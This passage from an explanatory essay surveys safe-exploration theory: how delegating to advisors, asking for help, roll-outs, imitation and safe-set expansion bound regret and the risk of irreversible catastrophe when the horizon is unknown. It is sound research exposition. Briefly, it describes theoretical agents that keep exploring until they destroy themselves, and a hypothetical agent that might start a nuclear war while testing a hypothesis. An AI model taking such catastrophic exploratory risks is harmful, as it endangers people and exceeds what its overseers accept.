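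If following the drawn hypothesis earns the agent less reward than following the true one would, the difference gives the agent evidence about which hypothesis is true. The agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln M, so it can't keep losing reward this way forever. Longer intervals make each mistake lose more reward, which is why ℓ appears under the square root.

The agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about whether the advisor might take an action, so watching the advisor is informative. Each delegation reduces the uncertainty by at least about ηε on average, up to a constant, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln M/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, Kosoy's exact formula gives a bound of about 6,060 delegations, however long the run. The proof counts the whole interval as lost whenever the agent delegates, which adds the factor (1 − γ)ℓ.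 It adds another factor of 1/η because the agent may draw the true hypothesis with probability only η.

The last two steps of the proof apply to a hypothetical agent that is told the truth whenever it would otherwise discard it. The real agent behaves identically unless it discards the truth, and the first term covers that case.

Longer intervals reduce the second term but increase the third and fourth. A lower threshold reduces the first but also increases the third and fourth. Kosoy balances them by making η proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and ℓ proportional to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink at the same rate, and under every hypothesis the normalised regret is at most a constant times

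(M⁶·ln M·(1/ε + A)·(b + 1))^(1/4)·(1 − γ)^(1/4)

Halving this bound requires an effective horizon 16 times as long. Unnormalised regret grows as the effective horizon to the power 3/4, whereas for the best bandit algorithms the power is 1/2.

The table gives Kosoy's settings for the panel, where b is 1, with the unspecified constant set to 1.

| Effective horizon | Interval length | Discard threshold | Bound on normalised regret |
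|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13 | 0.027 | 0.96 |
| 100 million | 40 | 0.0084 | 0.30 |
| 10 billion | 126 | 0.0027 | 0.096 |
| 1 trillion | 397 | 0.00084 | 0.030 |

At a horizon of a million steps, the bound is almost 200,000 times the agent's actual regret. Pressing a button on the panel once shows the agent what that button does, whereas the theorem also covers environments where evidence accumulates slowly.

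The bound also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. For ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and b = 100, it falls below 1 at an effective horizon of about 3.3 billion steps. For a million hypotheses, the required horizon is about 2 × 10⁴⁰ steps. A million is a small number of hypotheses, since the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about an environment can combine in about that many ways. Kosoy leaves bounds based on the number of states and actions to future work.

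The result for delegations is more encouraging, because their number grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). A horizon 16 times as long needs about twice as many delegations, so the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls by a factor of eight. For the panel at a horizon of a trillion steps, again with the constant set to 1, the chance of more than 761,000 delegations is at most about 13 per cent. That many delegations would be fewer than one per million steps. The guarantee limits this probability rather than the average number of delegations, because an agent that has discarded the truth might delegate any number of times.

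### Where the discount factor enters

Kosoy's algorithm is a metapolicy. The discount factor γ determines its interval length and discard threshold. The theorem also requires γ to be high enough that each hypothesis's Blackwell-optimal actions are optimal.

The agent doesn't need to know γ for this last requirement to hold. There are finitely many hypotheses, so the requirement holds at every long enough horizon, and the agent follows the same plan for a given hypothesis at all of these horizons.

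The interval length doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle either. An agent could lengthen its intervals over time, much as the doubling trick lengthens its phases. An interval of the wrong length wastes reward but can't lead to a trap by itself.

The threshold is different because it sets how much permanent risk the agent accepts. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.01, the proof allows up to a 9 per cent chance of discarding the true hypothesis. Restarting with a lower threshold can't undo that risk, just as restarting couldn't help the agent that waited for hints.

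### Could a single policy work at every horizon?

Kosoy proves that this algorithm is not anytime but does not rule out other algorithms that are, though nobody appears to have published one. The argument below is not Kosoy's and is not a complete proof, but it suggests that a sane advisor could make an anytime guarantee possible.

On the panel, delegating can restore a regret bound for an agent that uses neither γ nor a discard threshold. The agent delegates until a button gives a reward, then presses that button forever. It only presses a button the advisor has already pressed, so it can't break the panel. It loses one unit of reward on average, and its normalised regret is about 1 − γ at every horizon.

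The earlier impossibility argument doesn't apply here, because it works only if any evidence for a risky action could also appear where that action is fatal. A sane advisor never takes a fatal action, so seeing it take an action in a state proves that the action is safe there, like the infallible sign in the example with hints.

The same idea might work in any environment with finitely many states. For each state, the agent keeps a list of the actions it has seen the advisor take there, and it either takes an action on that list or delegates. Every action on the list preserves the best attainable long-run reward, so the agent never enters a trap.

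The agent must keep delegating, because the best action may still be missing from a list. It could delegate on the 1st, 4th, 9th and 16th visits to each state, and so on. In a million visits to a state, it delegates 1,000 times, or 0.1 per cent. For ε = 0.1, the chance that no long-run optimal action is on the list by then is below 10⁻⁴⁵. This schedule does not depend on γ, and the agent doesn't need to know ε.

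A full proof would also need an anytime method for finding the best of the listed actions. UCRL2 and TUCRL are anytime, but their guarantees assume that the agent can return to where it started. The proof would have to handle safe actions that are irreversible, such as going through a one-way door to a room with the same long-run reward.

The argument also depends on the agent recognising when it has returned to a state. In a large environment, it may never visit the same state twice, so it would have to judge whether an action that was safe in one state is also safe in a similar one, and that judgement could be wrong.

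### An advisor that sometimes errs

The argument for an anytime guarantee fails if the advisor can make fatal mistakes. Suppose the panel's advisor presses the fatal button with probability 1 in 1,000 and presses the other two equally often. An agent that delegates until a button gives a reward then breaks the panel with probability about 1 in 500, so its normalised regret never falls below about 0.002.

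No other fixed policy can avoid a lasting risk with this advisor. The advisor could make any sequence of presses whichever button is fatal, so the impossibility argument applies again. The agent can delegate many times before it acts, but each time the advisor might break the panel.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy's earlier version, does allow such an advisor. The agent doesn't see the reward, so it has to learn from the advisor both its goal and how to reach it safely. The environment doesn't have to be an MDP. The advisor is a "soft maximiser", which takes every action with some probability but favours actions with higher long-term value. The parameter β sets how strongly it favours them.

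The proof requires β to grow faster than N^(2/3), where N is the effective horizon. The exponent comes from balancing two kinds of loss:

1. The agent delegates whenever its best available action has an expected long-term loss above 1/(β·N^(1/x)), for some x that the designer chooses.
2. Acting alone on about N steps therefore costs up to N^(1−1/x)/β.
3. The agent delegates about N^(2/x) times. Each delegation costs about 1/β, for a total of N^(2/x)/β.
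4. The two totals grow at the same rate when x = 3. Both are then N^(2/3)/β, which goes to zero only if β grows faster than N^(2/3).

On the panel, this requires the advisor to avoid the fatal button far more reliably than it favours the paying one. With constants set to 1 and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the advisor may press the fatal button with a probability of at most about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 in 10⁴⁴, but it needs to press the paying button only about 10 per cent more often than the idle one. The agent delegates about 100 times at this horizon and 10,000 times at a horizon of a million steps.

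The probability of a fatal mistake goes to zero as the horizon grows, as it did with the metapolicy that waited for hints. But here both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on the horizon, as Kosoy explained to a reader of the essay.

An agent that didn't know the horizon might therefore still succeed, but only because its advisor knew the horizon and became more careful as it grew. A human advisor would have to make fewer fatal mistakes at work simply because the project was going to last longer.

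### Is a sane advisor too much to assume?

Kosoy's 2017 essay *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* replaced the soft maximiser with the sane advisor. The agent can now see its reward, and the optimal action no longer has to be the advisor's most likely choice, but the advisor may never make a fatal mistake. The essay also allows "corrupt" states, where neither the advisor nor the reward signal is reliable, for example because of tampering. The advisor must never enter a corrupt state, and only has to be sane outside them. Kosoy acknowledges that this is still unrealistic for humans in the real world.

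The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the research, likewise writes in *New paper* (2019) that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. It adds that the protection against traps would also cover harmful changes an agent makes to itself. This follows if the advisor recognises such changes as harmful, but a human might find them harder to recognise than a fatal button.

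A more basic objection is that people may act sanely only in situations they created themselves. Suppose an AI system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. The advisor might do serious damage, even if they would never have started such a project alone. Even if the system had imitated the advisor perfectly at every step, the advisor might be unable to continue, because the reasoning behind the earlier steps would be hidden inside the system.

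Kosoy proposes that the advisor keep a diary explaining its reasoning, and that the diary count as part of the environment. An agent that learns from the advisor would then have to keep the diary too. The advisor would not build a reactor, for example, without reading an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either. Critics might say that this merely assumes the system is transparent. Kosoy accepts that the proposal amounts to transparency, but argues that the transparency would follow from how the agent learns, without a separate technique.

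The proposal has no formal analysis yet. The theorem covers only finitely many states, but if the diary is part of the environment, every possible text is a different state, so an unlimited diary makes the number of states infinite. The copying strategy would work even less well, since the agent would hardly ever see the same diary text twice.

The advisor must also be ready to act at any step, which is unrealistic for a system that makes many decisions per second. The advisor could instead take over for a block of steps at a time, but treating each block as a single action makes the number of actions, and with it the regret bound, grow exponentially with the block's length. The theorem also assumes that delegation has no side effects, although a human advisor will at least remember being asked.

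### Dangers that the advisor can't handle

A sane advisor must respond perfectly to any danger that is already under way. If every step of delay carries some risk of disaster, even an otherwise harmless detour lowers the expected long-run reward, so a sane advisor must not take it. Kosoy points out that an advisor this capable could avoid every catastrophe without the agent's help.

Kosoy therefore developed a variant in which the advisor has to be sane only after the danger has passed. Until then, the advisor may waste time and may make fatal mistakes with a small probability δ per step. The risk from delay is on the same scale. MIRI describes the result as an agent that can mitigate catastrophes its advisor could not mitigate alone.

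In Kosoy's example, someone has to enter a secret code of n binary digits to end the danger. The advisor types and erases digits at random, but can recognise the right code once it is complete. The agent has a fixed list of candidate codes. It can enter one and then delegate to the advisor, whose reaction shows whether the code is right.

Suppose the code has 30 digits and each step carries a 1 in 24 million risk of disaster. The advisor alone would need around a billion steps to find the code, so disaster would be almost certain. Someone who knew the code would need about 30 steps, with a total risk of roughly 1 in 800,000.

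The guarantee for the agent is much weaker than this ideal. In the example, with a code of n digits, the risk per step falls as 1/n⁵ while the effective horizon grows as n⁶, and the bound on the agent's probability of disaster falls only as n^(−1/4). With constants set to 1, the bound is 43 per cent for 30 digits and reaches 10 per cent only at 10,000 digits.

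## Which other kinds of help work when the horizon is unknown?

Kosoy's guarantee covers only finitely many states, but a robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice. It has to apply the advisor's choices to similar situations, or get another kind of help.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a new input of n numbers on each step. The agent either picks an action itself or asks an advisor and takes the advisor's action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent's objective is the product of these probabilities over the actions it takes, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Its regret is the advisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the same inputs minus its own.

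An agent that avoids catastrophe with 99.99 per cent probability on each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps, so its average risk per step is misleading. Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal, because it only guarantees that the average regret per step goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues require both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the run length T grows.

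The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, so it learns only from the advisor's answers. To apply an answer to a new input, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Suppose the advisor chose some action for input x′. Taking that action for input x lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the advisor's own choice for x, by at most

L · (distance between x and x′)

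for some constant L. A doctor would probably respond in the same way to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that records only the size, and the distance has to reflect the jump. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need to measure distances reliably.

### Asking rarely can be fatal

Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret goes to 1 for every algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly doesn't survive, even though the advisor survives with certainty.

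The construction takes a random number between 0 and 1 as input and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, and the advisor knows which. The other is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and safe at its edges. The agent learns nothing about the next section from the advisor's answer in this one.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. In at least 9,000 sections it has to guess, so it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

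The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With a million sections, the dangers would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78 per cent chance of surviving.

### Advisors that an agent can learn to predict

The construction allows the advisor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity. For two actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class includes every possible assignment of actions. Policies that switch from one action to the other at some threshold have VC dimension 1, because given two different inputs, no threshold assigns the second action to the lower input and the first action to the higher one. In the construction above,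 the VC dimension equals the number of sections.

The inputs must also be spread out enough that no region receives more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. Otherwise, an adversary could choose inputs ever closer to the threshold and make the agent wrong every time. This condition is unnecessary when the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, is finite, but it is infinite even for thresholds.

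The algorithm combines learning with caution:

1. Keep a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class, and draw a policy at random according to the weights.
2. Find the closest earlier input for which the advisor, when asked, chose the action this policy recommends. If even that input is too far away, ask the advisor.
3. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
4. Also ask on a small random share of steps, and use the answers to update the weights.

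The agent makes fewer mistakes by learning, and it limits the risk from each mistake by asking about unfamiliar inputs. With one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes. Each adds at most about 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01. The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions, or one on 10 per cent of steps. For n-dimensional inputs and T steps, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

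The computation is much less manageable. For VC dimension 5 in the same example, the finite list may contain 10²⁸ policies, and the algorithm updates them all. The algorithm also takes T as an input, and its settings depend on it.

### From survival to reward

So far, the agent and advisor have been compared on the same inputs. In an MDP, actions determine which states come next, and a safe agent also has to collect reward. Plaut and colleagues left open whether both regret and the number of questions can be sublinear in T in this setting when mistakes are irreversible and nothing resets.

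The same group solved it in the later paper that contains the "Heaven or Hell" problem. That paper measures regret by comparing the rewards from separate runs by the agent and the advisor, so regret includes everything the agent loses through an irreversible mistake. Local generalisation now applies to transitions: in any given state, taking the advisor's action for a nearby state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as taking the advisor's action for the given state.

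The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

1. Start with an algorithm that learns to predict the advisor by seeing its action on every step. If the agent shows it only about k randomly chosen steps out of T, it makes at most T/k times as many mistakes over T steps as it would make over k steps with full information.
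2. Let the agent follow this algorithm only in familiar states, within distance ε of a state where the advisor took the same action. Elsewhere it asks. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the total risk of catastrophe.
3. Multiply that total risk by T. Apart from a smaller term for the mistakes themselves, this bounds the reward the agent loses, because landing in the wrong state can cost at most 1 per step.

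These figures again ignore constants and logarithms. With one-dimensional states and a million steps, the agent asks for help at random about 31,600 times and makes about 32 mistakes. It treats states within 0.001 of each other as similar, so its total risk is about 0.032 and its regret is at most about 32,000.

The third reduction needs no change to the algorithm. The proof treats any difference between the states the agent reaches and those the advisor would reach as a possible catastrophe. The agent never observes the probabilities of catastrophe, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and a single run satisfies the bound for every definition of catastrophe.

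Regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so their averages per step fall as about T^(−1/(2n+2)). They fall extremely slowly when n is large, meaning that the state is described by many numbers.

| Numbers that describe a state | Share after a million steps | Share after a trillion steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1 trillion |
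| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10⁴⁴ |

The agent has to ask the advisor about every region of the state space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper suggests that giving the agent some of the advisor's past decisions at the start would help.

### Does the doubling trick remove the need to know T?

The first two reductions use T to set how often the agent asks for help and how similar two states must be. Standard doubling tricks can remove the need to know T in the first reduction, where the number of mistakes may grow with T. They don't work for the second, which requires the total risk to shrink as T grows, although the paper says they can be used for both.

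In the example with one-dimensional states, a first phase of a million steps adds a risk of 0.032, a second phase of two million steps adds 0.027, a third adds 0.022, and so on. The total approaches 0.20. The first phase contributes the most risk, whereas for bandits the last phase contributed most of the regret, and running longer does not reduce the risk from the first phase. The third reduction multiplies the total risk by T, so the regret bound is linear in T.

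The paper explains why total regret can shrink only if the settings depend on T. If the advisor is optimal, no step has negative regret, so the total regret of a fixed policy can't fall as the run continues. For that total to go to zero, it must be zero throughout, so the policy would have to match the advisor perfectly while asking for help less and less often.

For some classes of advisor this is impossible. The following argument is not in the paper, but its example fits the paper's assumptions. On each step, a machine's dial shows a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent presses a green or a red button. The advisor always presses green, except perhaps in one narrow range of readings, where green might destroy the machine. If there is no such range, red always destroys the machine.

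1. Suppose there is no dangerous range. An agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps must, at some step m, have a positive probability of acting without asking.
2. If it might press red, it might destroy the machine, so it has to press green.
3. All the earlier readings differ from the one at step m. Some narrow range could therefore contain this reading and none of the earlier ones. If that range is dangerous, the agent sees exactly the same things before step m and presses green with the same probability.
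4. The agent therefore destroys the machine with some probability p above zero. Since p doesn't depend on T, its regret is linear.

An agent that knows T can make p smaller for longer runs, as in the theorem. The example with hints has the same separation between a metapolicy and a single policy.

A single policy can succeed with a different class of advisor. Suppose the advisor presses green below some unknown threshold and red above it. The agent needs to ask only when the reading lies between the highest one known to be green and the lowest one known to be red. For every other reading, it can infer the advisor's choice from earlier answers. This agent never makes a mistake, doesn't need to know T, and asks about 27 times on average in a million steps if the threshold is in the middle.

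### Trial runs without consequences

An advisor can't help if nobody knows which actions are safe. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) proposes a helper that provides roll-outs instead. The agent specifies a policy, and the helper reports what happens when that policy runs. A good simulator could do this even if nobody knows the best action.

Maillard and colleagues measure "active regret" to keep the agent from asking for unlimited roll-outs. Ortner, one of the co-authors, defines it in the project report *Structured and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* by counting each roll-out step as one on which the agent earned nothing. In a large class of environments with irreversible mistakes, the algorithm has active regret of order √T and uses only about log T roll-out steps.

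Plaut and colleagues object that both bounds depend on a parameter for how bad an irreversible action can be. They write that both the regret and the number of roll-outs become linear in the worst case.

It is unclear from the abstract whether the agent must know T, but a simple example suggests when it must. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.6 per step or go through a one-way door. Behind a good door, it always receives 1 per step. Behind a risky door, it receives either 1 per step forever or nothing forever, with equal probability, so it would do better on average to stay.

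A roll-out through a risky door succeeds half the time. The chance of twenty successes in a row is about one in a million, and of forty about one in a trillion. The number of roll-outs the agent needs therefore grows as log T, the same rate as in the theorem. But a risky door can produce any number of successes in a row, so, as with the hints, a policy that doesn't depend on T keeps a fixed chance of being wrong. If transitions were deterministic, one roll-out would show whether the door is risky, whatever the horizon.

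### Imitating for an unlimited run

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop reward from the problem. Their agent tries to act as the advisor would, and its guarantees cover a single run that never ends. Earlier theory on imitation assumed that the environment restarts, which Cohen and colleagues compare to training a driver who gets a new car after every crash.

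The advisor may act at random, and its behaviour may depend on the entire history. The agent starts with a list of models of the advisor, possibly infinite, and a probability for each. One model must be exactly right. On each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the models by their current probability. Keep a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it.
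2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
3. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the advisor to act, and use its choice to update the models.

For example, suppose one model gives action A a probability of 70 per cent and action B 30 per cent, and another gives each 50 per cent. The agent takes A 50 per cent of the time, takes B 30 per cent of the time, and asks for help the other 20 per cent.

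Let θₜ be the probability that the agent asks at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that over an infinite run

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ A·(24/w + 12)/α³

where A is the number of actions and w is the starting probability of the true model. The agent may ask infinitely often, but less and less frequently. If s is the right-hand side, it asks at most s^(1/3)·T^(2/3) times on average in the first T steps, for every T. Neither T nor a discount factor appears in the algorithm.

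Cohen and colleagues test it on an imaginary travel agency, where the advisor recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a particular random mix of features and leaves if the recommendations clearly don't fit it. The agent considers about half a million models of the advisor and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 per cent of recommendations, and no client left. The theorem guarantees far less, because with these settings s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the bound allows the agent to ask on every step until T exceeds that number.

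### What the imitator can promise

With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays among those the agent keeps, however long the run. As long as it stays, the probability that the agent takes a given action on its own is never higher than the probability that the advisor would take it. If we include the steps on which the agent asks the advisor, the probability of each action is at most 1 + θₜ times the advisor's.

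This gives strong protection against single fatal actions. If the advisor would never press a certain button, the probability that the agent ever presses it is at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion in the travel agency. If the advisor's probability of pressing it is at most one in a billion on any step, the agent's is at most two in a billion, as long as the agent keeps the true model.

This is consistent with the argument about the dial, because the designer chooses the lifetime risk α/w in advance. That risk stays the same for longer runs, whereas the guarantees from Plaut's group require a risk that goes to zero. A smaller α reduces the risk but makes the agent ask more. Halving α halves α/w and multiplies the bound s by eight.

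Catastrophes that build up over many steps are harder to rule out, because the factors 1 + θₜ multiply. Cohen and colleagues bound the probability of any event over t steps, provided the environment responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the advisor goes to zero, but it loosens as t grows. With four actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the bound is informative for a run of 1,000 steps only if the event's probability under the advisor is below about e^(−21,000,000).

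Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model is likely to match a real person exactly, and that designers have to estimate w to choose a sensible α. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound on the number of questions grows as 1/w⁴. They suggest letting the advisor act alone at first, which would usually raise the probability of the true model.

An agent that aims only to match its advisor also gets less reward than it could. In the three-button example, a perfect imitator loses half the available reward, whereas Kosoy's agent loses almost none. The guarantees for the agents from Plaut's group are also relative to the advisor's performance, so an agent can meet them and still perform badly if the advisor does.

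| Source | What the helper provides | Guarantee | Does the agent need the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Acts on request, never enters a trap and sometimes takes a best action | Normalised regret against the best policy goes to zero | Yes, as published |
| Plaut and colleagues | Shows its action on request | Total risk beyond the advisor's goes to zero as T grows | Yes, unless earlier answers can rule out every mistake |
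| The same group's extension to MDPs | Shows its action on request | Average reward lost relative to the advisor goes to zero as T grows | Yes, with the same exception |
| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | Reports the results of trial runs | Active regret of order √T in a large class of environments | Yes, if trial runs can mislead |
| Cohen and colleagues | Acts on request | The agent asks ever less often and never does what the advisor never would, except with a fixed small probability | No |

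## What does an unknown horizon mean for safe exploration?

An agent that minimises regret uses its horizon to decide how much evidence it needs before doing something it can't undo. A designer who sets the horizon therefore also sets the risk of ruin the agent will accept, perhaps without realising it. In the example with hints, where the first press of a button is final, an agent with γ = 0.999, and so an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, accepts a 1 in 236 chance of ruin. An agent that plans for a million steps accepts a 1 in 191,000 chance.

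### The cost of misjudging the horizon

If the agent plans for a million steps when only 1,000 count, its normalised regret is about 2.2 times what it needs to be. If it plans for 1,000 steps when a million count, the factor is about 88.

The two errors differ so much because evidence accumulates quickly in this example. The agent gives up one step's reward for each further hint, which cuts the chance of a wrong press by about a fifth, so a horizon a thousand times as long calls for only 28 more hints. Overestimating the horizon therefore loses at most 28 units of reward, while underestimating it loses about 4,200 on average because the risk of ruin is higher.

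However, overestimating the horizon loses a larger share of the available reward than underestimating it does (2.3 per cent compared with 0.42 per cent). The factor of 88 is so large partly because an agent that plans for the right horizon loses almost nothing. Assuming a long horizon is the better error for someone who cares about total reward or the chance of ruin, but not for someone who cares about the share of reward collected.

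Overestimating the horizon is also a worse error when evidence is weak. If each hint is right only 51 per cent of the time, an agent that plans for a million steps waits for about 17,000 hints. If only 1,000 steps count, it collects almost nothing, whereas pressing a button at random would collect half the available reward on average.

### Fixing a lifetime risk

Instead of guessing the horizon, a designer can fix the chance that the agent ever makes a fatal mistake. In the original example, the agent can press a button as soon as it leads by k hints. Each hint is four times as likely to name the right button as the wrong one, so the odds in favour of the leading button are then 4ᵏ to 1. With a lead of 7, they are 16,384 to 1, and the agent errs with probability 1/16,385. The right button's lead grows by 0.6 per hint on average, so the agent waits about 7/0.6, or 12 steps. Hence, at every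 effective horizon N,

normalised regret ≤ 11.7/N + 1/16,385

The agent doesn't need to know N. The table compares this policy with the best choice of lead for each horizon.

| Effective horizon | Regret with a lead of 7 | Best lead | Regret with the best lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0117 | 5 | 0.0092 |
| 1 million | 0.000073 | 10 | 0.000018 |
| 1 billion | 0.000061 | 15 | 0.00000003 |

The regret never falls below 0.000061, the probability of a wrong press. For horizons up to about 190,000 steps, waiting adds more to the bound than this risk does. The designer can cut the risk to about a quarter by increasing the lead by one, which adds less than two steps of waiting.

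### Who chooses the floor?

The designer chooses the floor by setting the lead, and this choice can amount to assuming a horizon. For example, a lead of 7 gives the lowest regret for horizons between about 9,000 and 36,000 steps. If the only harm from a wrong press is lost reward, a designer who chooses a lead of 7 is in effect planning for a horizon in that range.

The choice is different when the harm doesn't depend on how long the agent would have run. If a medical robot kills a patient, the death is equally bad whether the hospital meant to use the robot for a month or ten years. People can then decide what risk is acceptable without forecasting the length of the run. Patients and regulators might reasonably want a say in that decision, which is hard to give them if it is implicit in the choice of discount factor.

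Run length still matters if the agent makes many irreversible decisions. If it requires a lead of 7 each time, its chance of at least one fatal mistake in 1,000 decisions is about 6 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1/16,385 without knowing in advance how many decisions there will be, a designer can allow decision number i a share 1/(i(i + 1)) of that total. These shares never add up to more than 1. The first decision then requires a lead of 8 and the thousandth a lead of 17, which takes about 28 steps.

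Some guarantees called "anytime" do not cover an unknown future in this way. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) uses past runs to plan a schedule of policy updates and limits the probability of at least one unsafe update to ε + δ. Its guarantee is "anytime" in that it holds for any number of past runs, but the number of future candidate updates is fixed.

### The case against asymptotic optimality

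Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent keeps exploring until it destroys itself or can no longer destroy itself. This risk remains even though asymptotic optimality seems to avoid the choice of a floor, since it requires only that the agent eventually act optimally.

Weakening the standard so that the gap to optimal value has to vanish only on average over time hardly helps. The agent still destroys itself eventually, unless opportunities to do so stop taking up a steady share of its steps. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump, because it could not rule out that it was missing a great deal.

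A Bayesian agent can decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start and giving up if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the reward will never come rises to at least 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop.

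This agent may miss a better reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable. Its decision still depends on the horizon, because the same calculation rules out another attempt only for effective horizons below about 102 steps.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a reason not to settle for Bayes-optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible worlds, but it acts in only one, and without a guarantee for each world it is unclear why it should do well in that one.

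Kosoy responds by keeping such guarantees but making them asymptotic in the discount instead of in time. An agent can ruin itself at the start and still satisfy a guarantee that is asymptotic in time, whereas a limit in the discount includes the full loss. But no agent can meet this standard in every computable environment, so the designer has to restrict the environments or provide help. Where only a metapolicy can meet it, someone still has to supply the horizon.

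A critic described an agent that assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial. If the agent used Thompson sampling, it would have a 5 per cent chance of starting a war in each learning period. Kosoy expected the agent to discard that hypothesis first, because its initial policy would lose value much faster if the hypothesis were true. Kosoy offered this as an idea to formalise and had not proved it.

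*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that average-case regret bounds still permit single errors. It lists as open the problem of finding an algorithm that achieves sublinear regret even when the environment contains traps and isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

### Expanding a safe set

An agent can learn a great deal without deliberately testing a dangerous action if it starts somewhere safe and expands outward. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use the example of a rover on Mars. The rover knows where each move will take it, but it has to learn from noisy measurements which places are safe. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, works as follows:

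1. Start with a set of states that are known to be safe.
2. Measure the safety of the states the agent visits, and compute a lower confidence limit for each.
3. For each nearby state, subtract L times its distance from this limit, where L is the fastest rate at which safety can change. If the result is still above the safety threshold, the nearby state is safe too.
4. Add that state to the safe set if the agent can reach it and return safely.
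5. Travel through the safe set to the most uncertain state on its edge, and repeat.

The experiments use L = 0.08, so if the lower limit for one cell of the map is 0.24 above the threshold, the agent can certify cells up to three cells away, provided that it can reach them and return.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. The confidence limits include an allowance that grows slowly with the number of measurements, so safety doesn't require a horizon. The reward guarantee does use a discount factor, γ. After exploring, the agent's discounted reward is within 2β/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where β is a chosen tolerance. This amounts to a loss of at most 2β per step at any discount. With the experiments' settings, β has to exceed 0.08, so the guarantee allows a loss of more than 0.16 per step.

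In a simulation using Martian terrain data, CoLSAFE-MDP explored in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe state. An earlier method took 10.73 seconds and entered one. Murali and colleagues report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, but their count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 cells on the map, so it is unclear what they counted. They also set δ to 0.05, which means the guarantee allows a 1 in 20 chance of entering an unsafe state. That would be too weak for many missions if entering one meant losing the rover.

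The guarantee depends on knowing L. If the ground can drop faster than L allows, the agent may certify the edge of a cliff as safe. It also depends on knowing where each action leads. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows actions with random results, but still requires safe arrival at any new state and a safe return to the current safe set.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) expands a set of safe policies, but points out that no algorithm can discover safe policies disconnected from that set, because testing them would require using policies that might be unsafe. If the only route to a rich sampling site crosses ground that the rover can't certify as safe, it will never reach the site. The best possible guarantee therefore compares the agent with the best policy it could reach safely from its starting set, not with the best policy overall.

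### Falling back on a safe policy

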